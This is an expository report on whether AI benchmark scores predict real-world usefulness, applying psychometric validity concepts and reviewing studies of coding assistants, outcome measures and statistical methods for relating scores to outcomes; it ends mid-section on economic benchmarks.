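# Testing whether AI evaluation scores predict real-world usefulness

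## What it means for a score to predict usefulness

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare AI systems. Benchmarks cover school mathematics, medical licensing questions, software repair and hundreds of other subjects. Developers publish the scores when they release a new system, and buyers, forecasters and regulators take a higher score as a sign that the system is more useful. Usefulness here means the difference between what people achieve with a system and what they would have achieved without it or with another one. When people infer usefulness from a score, they are making a prediction that may be right, and they can check it against what happens once people use the system. Most of the vocabulary for such a check comes from psychologists, who had the same problem with tests for schoolchildren, patients and job applicants.

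### How a score comes about, and who relies on it

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of grade-school math word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (give a short answer to each problem) and a metric (exact match with the stored answer). The tester gives the system the problems, marks each answer right or wrong, and reports the percentage right. Other benchmarks follow the same scheme with a different metric. In some, human raters or a second language model grade the answers. In SWE-bench, the system gets a real bug report or feature request from a public software project, and succeeds if the altered code passes the project's tests.

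The percentage is less exact than it looks, because it depends on how the tester sets up the test. Reiter's January 2025 blog post *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?* mentions an analysis of one version of SWE-bench in which a reported 48.9% could mean anything between 20% and 60%, depending on how the tester measured it.

Researchers use scores to show that a new method beats the old one. In *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), an AI team lead says that a paper that fails to beat the benchmark will not get published. Product teams use scores to detect when a new version has got worse and to shortlist models. Scores also have a legal role in the European Union. Article 51 of the AI Act classifies general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" as carrying systemic risk, and it lists benchmarks among the tools for recognising them. Recital 111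 adds that such benchmarks "should be strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and of the risk. One study in the European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies* about such models proposes identifying them by their results on a set of existing benchmarks. Whether those benchmarks predict that well would have to be tested.

### Predictive, construct and incremental validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the simplest way to validate a test. The investigator gives the test, separately measures what it should predict, and computes the correlation between the two. Psychologists call what the test should predict the criterion. For AI systems, this report calls it the outcome measure, and it might be work accepted, time saved or errors avoided. If the investigator measures the outcome some time after the test, the correlation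 is evidence of predictive validity, the degree to which scores forecast an outcome measured later and outside the test.

A test can predict how well someone will do a job without resembling the job. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but whose block test may still predict something the employer does care about. Similarly, a law firm could choose its AI system by a score on chess puzzles if that score predicted the quality of the system's memos.

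Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. It becomes important when no single outcome defines the attribute being tested, as with reasoning or anxiety. Several kinds of evidence are then needed. The score should rise and fall with things that are expected to accompany the attribute, and show no relationship with things that should be unrelated to it.

If a buyer needs AI for one job that never changes, a good correlation between the score and the outcome is enough. But Cronbach and Meehl point out that practical users of tests keep having to make predictions about new situations, for which nobody has measured a correlation, and can then rely only on a general idea of what the test measures. A firm that has found that a benchmark predicts the quality of its letters has learned little about contracts, unless it has reason to think the benchmark measures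 something both jobs need.

Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, not to the test itself. If he is right, we can't say whether a benchmark is valid until we specify what we want to conclude from its scores. Even then, the answer won't be a plain yes or no. Messick (1990) wrote in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* that validity "is a matter of degree, not all or none".

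Messick names two ways a score can mislead, and AI benchmarks have examples of both. First, a test may be too narrow. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so AIME results would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers, where language models struggle. Second, a test may pick up things unrelated to the attribute. A strict answer format can lower the score of a system that had the right answer, and familiarity with the questions can raise a score. In AI, this familiarity usually comes from contamination, the presence of test questions in a system's training data. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably raised GSM8K scores over the years, since models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind.

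Reiter's post shows that even a fairly realistic benchmark can leave out a lot. He compared SWE-bench with a workplace study by Pandey and colleagues (2024), in which 26 engineers used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot on real projects and kept detailed logs. The engineers saved about a third of their time on tasks where they used it, with the largest gains on documentation and repetitive code and the smallest on debugging and restructuring. SWE-bench tests only whether a system can resolve issues with working code, not whether the code is clear, secure and fast or how well a person can work with the system. Reiter suspected that a third was an overestimate, because people may work differently when they know they are being studied. He knew of no data at the time on whether systems with high SWE-bench scores would also do well in a study like Pandey's.

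Incremental validity is how much a score improves a prediction made from other available information. Hunsley and Meyer, in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (2003), credit the idea to the psychologist Lee Sechrest, who wanted a new test to improve on what a short interview and a few biographical facts reveal. They add that the improvement must justify the test's cost.

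This requirement is hard for AI benchmarks to meet. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so almost any benchmark will correlate with almost any outcome. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tried to control for this. It tested 23 open-weight models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and on eight other tasks that require everyday knowledge the text does not state. It then checked whether the commonsense scores improved predictions for a family of models that the statistical model had not seen, beyond what each model's size and its results on three unrelated benchmarks could predict. The scores helped consistently on only a few of the eight tasks, chiefly one about characters with false beliefs and one about whether a story is physically possible. Cleaned-up versions of the four benchmarks did not predict better than the originals,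 so repairing faulty questions may not improve predictive validity. However, the eight tasks are themselves tests, and work in an office or a hospital differs from a benchmark much more than another test does.

### Three claims that a score can carry

People who cite a score may be making any of three claims, often without choosing between them. The level claim is that the score matches the real-world success rate, so a system that scores 60% on the test will complete 60% of real tasks. The ranking claim is that a system with a higher score is more useful. The gain claim is that a rise in score brings a proportionate rise in usefulness.

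Suppose an office tries three systems for drafting replies to customers and counts how many drafts its staff can send unchanged. The figures are invented and, for simplicity, unaffected by chance.

| System | Benchmark score | Drafts sent unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25% |
| B | 80% | 35% |
| C | 90% | 36% |

The ranking claim holds here because the order is the same in both columns. The level claim fails because a manager who took B's score at face value would expect 80 usable drafts in a hundred and get 35. The gain claim also fails. From A to B, the score rises by 20 points and the share of usable drafts by 10, so the next 10 points of score should add about 5 points of usable drafts, but they add only 1. If the office's old templates already gave a usable letter 30% of the time, A, at 25%, would leave the staff worse off, even though the ranking would still be correct.

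The level claim is the strongest of the three because, if it held for every system, the other two would follow. The gain claim implies the ranking claim, but the ranking claim implies neither of the others.

How much a score needs to predict depends on the decision. A buyer choosing among the three systems needs only the ranking. A manager who wants to send letters without reading them needs the level. Someone deciding whether C is worth a higher price than B needs the gain, as does anyone who forecasts productivity from rising scores. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that leaderboards exist to inform deployment decisions, and proposes judging them by how well a system's rank inside the test agrees with its rank outside it. This is a sensible standard for the ranking claim, but a leaderboard could meet it perfectly and still not help the manager decide whether to send letters unread.

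### How rarely anyone checks

Bean and colleagues carried out the largest review of the question. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, all from 2024 or earlier. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them further to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

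Of these papers, 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of the papers therefore give readers no way to tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck. The 53.4% figure is probably too high, because an argument that the tasks resemble real work was enough to count as evidence. It is also unreliable, because in a sample of 46 papers that two reviewers coded independently, they agreed on this item only 53.7% of the time.

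The review's appendix has evidence more directly related to usefulness. The reviewers recorded whether each paper compared its benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting, such as comparing scores on medical questions with results from supporting doctors in practice. They found 23 papers that did and 308 cases with no such comparison. In 119 cases they judged the benchmark itself realistic, which may be true but doesn't test whether its scores predict results elsewhere. The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, where practice may be better or worse.

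There is little evidence that the situation has improved since 2024. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) write that "few, if any" benchmarks have a validation of this kind. They had no trusted benchmark to use as a reference, so they compared 56 benchmarks with one another, using results from 53 models. If labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" marked different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. One possible explanation is that models that are good at one kind of task are good at the others too. That would support the ranking claim but weaken the case that a new benchmark has incremental validity. Another is that the benchmarks share a format and reward whatever helps with that format. The study also found some signs of this.

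Evidence from deployments is more limited. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reviews 28 documented cases in education, healthcare and software engineering, and reports that systems with strong scores often failed to be reliably useful. A collection of cases can show that this happens, but not how often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

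In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States who worked in research, product development and policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few took a score as an absolute measure. In the terms used above, they generally accepted the ranking claim and distrusted the level claim. They were also more likely to reject a model for a low score than to choose one for a high score. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, while a software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark. Giving low scores more weight makes sense, because a system that fails on clean, well-specified tasks will probably fail on messier ones too, while one that succeeds may still fail on tasks outside the test. The sample was small and skewed, with some participants recruited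 through others' recommendations, and they were describing the models of 2024.

People may also follow a score that they distrust. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 staff of the City of Amsterdam, in which neither data scientists nor managers could connect a leaderboard number with their own use of a model. Yet they said that raw scores would still tempt them to choose the top model over others that might do equally well in practice and suit the city better in other ways.

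### The steps of a validation

The office with the customer letters could test whether the scores predict usefulness, rather than simply trusting or ignoring them. It would choose an outcome to measure before anyone looks at a leaderboard. The outcome might be how many drafts are sent unchanged, how many minutes each letter takes, or how many complaints arrive a month later. The system that does best on one of these may not do best on another.

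Next it would relate scores to that outcome across as many systems as possible, since two or three are too few to establish a relationship. This comparison can show which of the three claims holds, and whether the score improves on predictions made from a model's size or price.

In the next test, the office's own staff handle real letters at their usual pace. A draft that looks fine to an examiner may take a clerk longer to check than to write from scratch.

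If the system passes, the office follows its use for some months, because people may learn what it is good for, stop reading its drafts carefully, or start giving it harder letters. The office retests the system when the developer changes the model, or when the staff or the letters change. Messick called validation a continuing process for much the same reason, because it is never fully settled whether a score means the same thing for other people and in other settings.

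## Choosing the outcome that stands for usefulness

An evaluator should choose the outcome measure before seeing any benchmark scores, because there are enough measures to support almost any conclusion. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 measures of productivity or related things such as satisfaction. A typical study used five. If a benchmark predicted nothing, and each of the 187 measures had a one-in-twenty chance of favouring the top-scoring system by luck, about nine would favour it. An evaluator who already knew the scores could then pick five of those nine.

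Most research on outcome measures concerns programming, where the work leaves a record at every stage. The same difficulties arise with letters or medical notes but are harder to see.

### Usefulness as a change in what a person can do

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, a position paper of May 2026, Mondal and Bhardwaj define usefulness, which they call utility, as the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal because they used an AI system. They describe that ability, C, as a list of measurable indicators:

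C(u, G, D, t) = (I₁, I₂, …, Iₖ)

Here u is the person, G the goal, D the setting and t the time of measurement. For a clerk who answers customers' letters, the indicators might be letters finished per day, the share of letters with errors, and how often the clerk spots a mistake in a draft. The utility of a system y is then

U(u, G, y, D, t) = C_after(u, G, y, D, t) − C_before(u, G, D, t)

The evaluator measures each indicator after the person has worked with the system, subtracts a baseline, and keeps the differences as a list. A system's utility can differ between a new clerk and an experienced one, or between the first week and the sixth month.

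The baseline can be either the same person before they ever used the system, or the same person working without it now. For example, a clerk who finished 20 letters a day before the system arrived might, six months later, finish 30 with it and 16 on days when it is down. The system adds 14 letters a day compared with her unassisted work today, but only 10 compared with her work six months ago. The present-day baseline makes the system look better because she has come to depend on it and now finishes 4 fewer letters a day without it. Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend the present-day baseline for measuring immediate help and the earlier one for measuring lasting change. To find out whether the clerk's own skill has improved, the evaluator has to compare her unassisted work at both times, which here shows a loss of 4 letters a day.

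Comparing the clerk's work with the earlier baseline can mislead, because over six months the clerk may have gained experience or the letters may have become easier. The evaluator therefore also needs to compare the clerk with similar clerks who did not get the system.

If the same people try two systems against the same baseline, the baseline cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one system's utility from the other's. Testing only the ranking claim therefore doesn't require a baseline, though a buyer still needs one to decide whether to buy any system at all.

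A buyer eventually needs one verdict, and can get it by weighting the change in each indicator and adding up the results. Mondal and Bhardwaj treat this sum as a way of reporting the result and keep it out of the definition, because it can hide a loss on one of the indicators. The weights are also a matter of judgement. The office can't measure how many extra letters make up for one that misinforms a customer. Some may object that this makes the method subjective, but Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that people who build benchmarks make the same kind of choice without stating it.

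### Three ways to choose the wrong outcome

Mondal and Bhardwaj also describe three common failures, based on a set of cases that they number as 28, 25 and 24 in different places. They selected cases in which something had gone wrong, and several involve older technology, such as hospital alarms. They illustrate their own method with an imaginary company and have not yet tried it on a real one. Their list of failures is best read as a set of warnings, some of which have better evidence elsewhere.

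In the failure called proxy displacement, a convenient measure replaces the one that matters. A clear example is an algorithm that predicted American patients' health-care costs and helped identify who needed extra care. Costs are easy to find in billing records, but they depend on how much care a patient has received as well as on how ill the patient is. Among patients with the same score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses on average than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of the people enrolled automatically, but would have made up 46.5% without this bias. Neither a more accurate prediction of costs nor a harder benchmark for predicting them would have solved the problem.

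Temporal collapse means mistaking short-term performance for lasting ability. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several experiments that show how far the two can differ. In one, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI did not finish faster by a statistically significant margin, and they scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In trials with 1,222 participants, AI improved immediate results but lowered later unassisted ones by about 0.4 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. However, another trial found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Because AI help can raise or lower later unaided performance, an evaluator who cares about lasting skill has to test people without the system.

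In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so part of this gap may exist because people who needed help were more likely to ask for it.

Distributional concealment means that an average hides what happens to particular groups. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite personalised-learning software, which may help weaker students much less than stronger ones while the average score rises. They also imagine a company considering a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that tickets close 32% faster, but a closer study gives a utility of +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. If the company had three seniors for every junior, the average for those two groups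 would be about +0.2, which would hide the harm to juniors.

### What people report

Asking users is the cheapest way to measure an outcome, and it tends to give the most favourable results. Wittig and colleagues found more positive effects where studies recorded perceptions than where they took objective measurements. *Vibe Coding* (2026), another review of AI-assisted programming, found that the highest claims, mostly from users and vendors, were about 70 percentage points above the lowest, which came from independent measurement. Some of that gap comes from differences in tools, tasks and people, but users can also misjudge the effect. In an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

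Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. The median respondent said their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. METR also asked how much more their work was worth to them, their team or their leadership with AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

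METR gives an example of how a large speedup can add little value. A researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website. Building it by hand would have taken thirty times as long. If AI doesn't change the speed of the rest of the week's work, the same tasks would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without it. The researcher can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast, even if the website hardly matters.

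The value figures are also uncertain. METR expected two of its three value questions to get roughly equivalent answers, but they did not, so the wording affects the result. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

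Self-report is still the right measure of satisfaction or strain, which only the user can judge. It is a poor substitute for a clock.

### What a clock measures

Timing people avoids errors of memory, but the result depends on which tasks the evaluator times. In a May note, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each a day. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still splits the day equally and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

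The old day's work took eight hours and would now take six, a gain of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two and depends on how well extra pull requests substitute for documents. If value is the square root of documents multiplied by pull requests, it rises from √16 to √32, or by 41%. When METR supposes that AI cuts the time for each pull request from five hours to one, the three gains become 67%, 124% and 200%.

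This ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. METR acknowledges that the ordering could reverse if they don't, and the evidence on self-report gives some reason to doubt that they do. Even so, the example shows why timing only the tasks people now choose to do with AI can exaggerate its value, since some of those tasks are worth doing only because AI has made them quicker.

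AI may also change the quality of the work produced on a given task, as some developers in METR's later experiments reported (METR, 2026). A time measure therefore needs a standard that the work must meet before it counts as finished.

### From volume to accepted work to use

Counting output is easy, and AI raises the count most where the unit is smallest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. For agents that work alongside the developer, they found these increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

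| Unit of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to work that people still do themselves, such as reviewing, testing and preparing a release. Their main comparison is between a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases, for all tools together. This slightly overstates the gap, because the 180% includes agents that work on their own, whose effect on releases they could not estimate. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, which may bias the estimates, although two non-AI tools examined in the same way had much smaller lasting effects. A count of releases also ignores how much each one contains, which may vary widely.

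Accepted output is a stricter measure than volume because somebody has to approve the work. Organisations already record approvals, but the standard of approval can change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 28 months of records for 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technical chief told staff to double the number of merged pull requests (changes accepted into the company's code) per engineer. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

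He and his colleagues then compared each developer's output with the same developer's earlier output and with coworkers' output in the same month. They estimated that adopting AI and continuing to use it multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at the same time, and the researchers couldn't tell from the data how much of it AI caused.

He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. A merged pull request in 2026 had therefore often passed a different check from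 one in early 2025. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but many defects never lead to a reversal, and the reversal rate is a poor measure of how easy the code will be to maintain.

The increase also differed greatly between old and new code. After adopting AI, developers produced 44% more pull requests in projects created since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. A company with mostly old code could therefore gain much less than the overall figure suggests.

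Approval can serve as an outcome only if the people giving it examine the work properly. The office might count drafts that clerks send unchanged, but that number would also rise if the clerks stopped reading them. The same condition applies to maintainers' decisions on whether to merge AI-written code.

Downstream results come closest to measuring usefulness because they show whether anyone benefits from the work. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps and measured how much people used them in the first three months. On Apple's App Store, the number of new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings for each month's new apps stayed roughly level, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new apps on Google's store and of new Chrome extensions did not rise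 either.

Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or are good but going unnoticed. Downstream results usually have this problem because they depend on much besides the AI system. They also take time to appear. App stores leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may be valuable even though it is never downloaded from a store.

### One assistant, three verdicts

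Suppose a software firm gives its developers a coding assistant and compares an ordinary month before the change with an ordinary month after it. The figures are made up, and nothing else at the firm has changed.

| Outcome | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes merged in the month | 100 | 150 | Large gain |
| Customer requests resolved and not reopened within 60 days | 40 | 41 | No clear difference |
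| Median days from a request to a working fix | 10 | 13 | Worse |

All three results can be true together. Most of the 50 extra changes might be internal tools that nobody had thought worth building, or repairs to other recent changes. The reviewers have 50% more changes to check, so an urgent fix waits longer for review.

The choice of outcome would also affect whether a benchmark appears to predict usefulness. If the firm tried several assistants, and those with higher scores produced more changes and longer queues, the scores would predict the number of merged changes well. They would not predict how many requests the firm resolves, and higher scores would go with longer waiting times.

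If customers pay the firm for quick, lasting fixes, it should judge the assistant by resolved requests and waiting time. But resolved requests are few, and a monthly count of about 40 commonly varies by six or so through chance alone, so a real improvement of 10% could take many months to detect. Merged changes can give an earlier signal if the firm has checked that they rise and fall with resolved requests. The firm should also measure reviewers' workload, because an assistant that helps people write code may make more work for those who check it.

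Mondal and Bhardwaj propose that organisations register such choices before deployment, including the people and setting, the outcomes, the comparison, the timetable and the groups to report separately. This makes it harder to switch to a more flattering outcome once the results are in. The firm could register a short plan to compare teams with and without the assistant over the next six months, using the median time from a customer's request to a fix that lasts 60 days. It would report old and new products separately and count an improvement of less than one day as too small to be worth paying for.

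## Measuring how well scores predict outcomes

To check whether scores predict an outcome, an evaluator needs a table of both for several systems. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) includes such a table for nine models that steer a wheeled robot to a given point in a room. Each model ran in a simulated copy of the room, which serves as the benchmark, and on a real robot, where its performance is the outcome. The simulator was set up much as it was for a 2019 research competition. The scores run from 0 to 1 and reward reaching the goal by a short route.

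| Model | Score in simulator | Score on robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| F | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| G | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| H | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| I | 0.37 | 0.53 |

### Testing the ranking, the level and the forecast

The usual measure for the ranking claim is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if both columns put the models in the same order, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The evaluator ranks the models in each column, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and calculates

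ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. D is fourth in the simulator and second on the robot, so its d is 2. B and C share second and third place in the simulator, so each gets rank 2.5. The squared differences add up to 35.5, and ρ is 1 − 213/720, or 0.70.

In eight of the 36 possible pairs, the model with the higher simulated score did worse on the robot. Kadian and colleagues count nine, presumably because their unrounded figures separate B from C. Some of these errors are larger than others. Choosing B over E would lower the score on the robot by 0.03, while choosing H over I would lower it by 0.20. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a comparison of robot simulators, therefore adds a measure that accounts for the size of the mistake. For each model, the evaluator finds the largest gap in real performance among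 the misordered pairs that include it, then averages these gaps over all the models. Here the average is 0.11. A buyer who chose the top model in the simulator would have made no mistake, because A is also the best on the robot.

To test the level claim, the evaluator plots the outcome against the score and fits a straight line, called a calibration line. For these nine models it is

robot score = 0.24 + 0.49 × simulator score

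If the level claim held, the line would start at 0 and have a slope of 1, and the points would lie close to it. Instead, a model that scores 0.80 in the simulator should get about 0.63 on the robot. The slope also means that a rise of 0.10 in the simulator goes with a rise of about 0.05 on the robot, and the gain claim would hold at that rate if the points followed the line closely. A correlation can't replace fitting the line, because it would stay the same if every robot score were half as high, even though anyone who took the simulated scores at face value would then be much further off.

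A line fitted to nine models may still predict a tenth badly. The evaluator can check this by leaving out each model in turn, fitting the line to the other eight, and forecasting the missing robot score. These forecasts are off by 0.12 on average. A guess that ignores the simulator and uses the average robot score of the other eight models is off by only 0.10. So the simulated scores make the forecasts slightly worse, even though their Pearson correlation with the robot scores (calculated from the scores rather than their ranks) is 0.60. This is largely because of model I. When it is left out, the slope of the line doubles to 0.98, and the forecast for its robot score is 0.24, while the actual score is 0.53.

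### Small samples, noisy measures and narrow ranges

A correlation calculated from only nine or ten models is very uncertain. The standard method for a 95% interval converts the correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and converts the two results back. For ten models with a correlation of 0.70, z is 0.87 and the margin is 0.74, so the interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.92, and the benchmark could be anything from nearly useless to excellent. With 50 models and the same correlation, the interval would be 0.52 to 0.82.

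Noise in either measure lowers the correlation. Psychologists call the share of variation that reflects real differences a measure's reliability, and they call the resulting loss attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between benchmark scores and outcomes is 0.80. The benchmark has thousands of questions and a reliability of 0.9, but the office has judged each system on only a few letters, so the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.5. The office will see a correlation of about 0.80 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.54, and may reject a good benchmark because the outcome measure is unreliable. Judging four times as many letters per system would raise the outcome measure's reliability to 0.8 and the observed correlation to 0.68.

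An evaluator can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This requires good estimates of both reliabilities, so collecting more data is safer than making a larger correction. For example, if the score's reliability is 0.9 and the outcome's is 0.8, but the evaluator assumes 0.5 for the outcome, an observed correlation of 0.68 becomes 1.01, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

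Benchmark scores can also be noisy, because testers run the same benchmark differently. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those of HELM, an older collection of benchmark results. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but 0.25 on four others where a freely written answer had to match the reference answer exactly. The lower correlation is probably because HELM shows models sample answers first and Desai and colleagues did not. These figures are rough, because only three models appeared in both sets of results.

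A narrow range of models also lowers the correlation. If a group's scores have only a fraction u of the original spread, and the line and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For r = 0.80 and u = 1/3, this is 0.267/0.657, or about 0.41. The correlation is lower because the differences between the models have shrunk while everything else that affects the outcome varies as much as before, not because the benchmark has become worse. Buyers often face this lower correlation, since they tend to choose among a few strong systems. A vendor can show a much higher correlation by adding some weak, old models to a chart, but that won't help anyone choose among the three best current models.

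### Release date, model family and format

Newer models tend to have higher scores, and they also tend to do better work. A benchmark can therefore correlate with usefulness merely because both rise over time. To see what remains, an evaluator can calculate a partial correlation, which removes the part of each measure that release date predicts. Suppose the score and the outcome each have a correlation of 0.80 with release date and 0.70 with each other. The partial correlation is

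(0.70 − 0.80 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.80²) = 0.06/0.36 = 0.17

In this example, a buyer would do better by choosing the newest model than by comparing scores. But if newer models are more useful because they are more capable, and the benchmark measures that capability, then adjusting for release date removes part of the real relationship between scores and usefulness.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that statistical estimates of a language model's ability, based on its benchmark scores, often reflect the model's size instead. When Kearns separated ability from size, the ability estimates better predicted performance on new benchmarks.

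Models from the same family share training data and design, so ten versions of two models provide much less evidence than ten unrelated models. To allow for this, evaluators can test forecasts on a model family that wasn't used to make them, as Gevers and Daelemans did with commonsense benchmarks. Before any adjustment, one benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.88 with a task about characters' false beliefs. After they controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks, none of the correlations between the commonsense benchmarks and the eight tasks they studied was statistically significant.

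Yet in their forecasts, adding commonsense scores raised R² for the false-belief task from about −0.28 to 0.48. R² is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than guessing the average, so forecasts from model size and unrelated benchmarks alone were worse than guessing the average. This improvement is compatible with the results of the significance tests, which could easily miss a real effect with only 23 models and so many controls. Controlling for model family also removes differences between families that help with forecasts.

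Comparing rankings is the simplest approach and may be the most useful for someone choosing a model. A model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on one of the eight tasks by an average of six places out of 23. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically shared about one model, or none.

A shared format can also make two tests agree. When Desai and colleagues compared pairs of benchmarks, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. The effect was clearest when a language model graded free-form answers. An office that uses a language model to grade both its benchmark and its letters can therefore expect some correlation that comes only from the grader's biases. Having people grade some of the same letters would show how much of the correlation comes from those biases.

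Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's name can be misleading. BBQ is a test of social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. But models' rankings on this score are more similar to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

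### Do economic benchmarks add anything?

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work, which should make them better predictors of usefulness. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) introduces EconEvals, a benchmark built from real chatbot conversations and from requests that a language model wrote while playing a worker. It covers the work activities of all 1,016 occupations in a US government list. Another language model grades the answers.

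Wan and colleagues tested whether EconEvals predicts results on GDPval, a benchmark of tasks that professionals in 44 occupations supplied from their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Across ten models, the rank correlation between the two within an occupation averaged 0.67. In most comparisons, EconEvals predicted GDPval results at least as well as general benchmarks did, although only seven of nine were statistically significant. The EconEvals questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, and Wan and colleagues estimate that GDPval's cost more than $500,000.

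For one occupation, a correlation of 0.67 among ten models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.91. An average over dozens of occupations is steadier, but every occupation uses the same ten models, so the average may not hold for other models. EconEvals could still be a cheap way to decide which models to test on GDPval. Its tasks require shorter pieces of work, such as legal research where a GDPval task might require a finished brief.

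Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a much larger collection of models to test whether economic benchmarks measure anything that other benchmarks miss. The data come from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. On 6 July 2026, the leaderboard had usable results on 12 benchmarks for 421 configurations, each a model with a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks are economic: a set of computer tasks carried out through text commands, a set of banking tasks, a test of using software tools, and GDPval. The main analysis uses only the 96 configurations with results on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before looking at the data.

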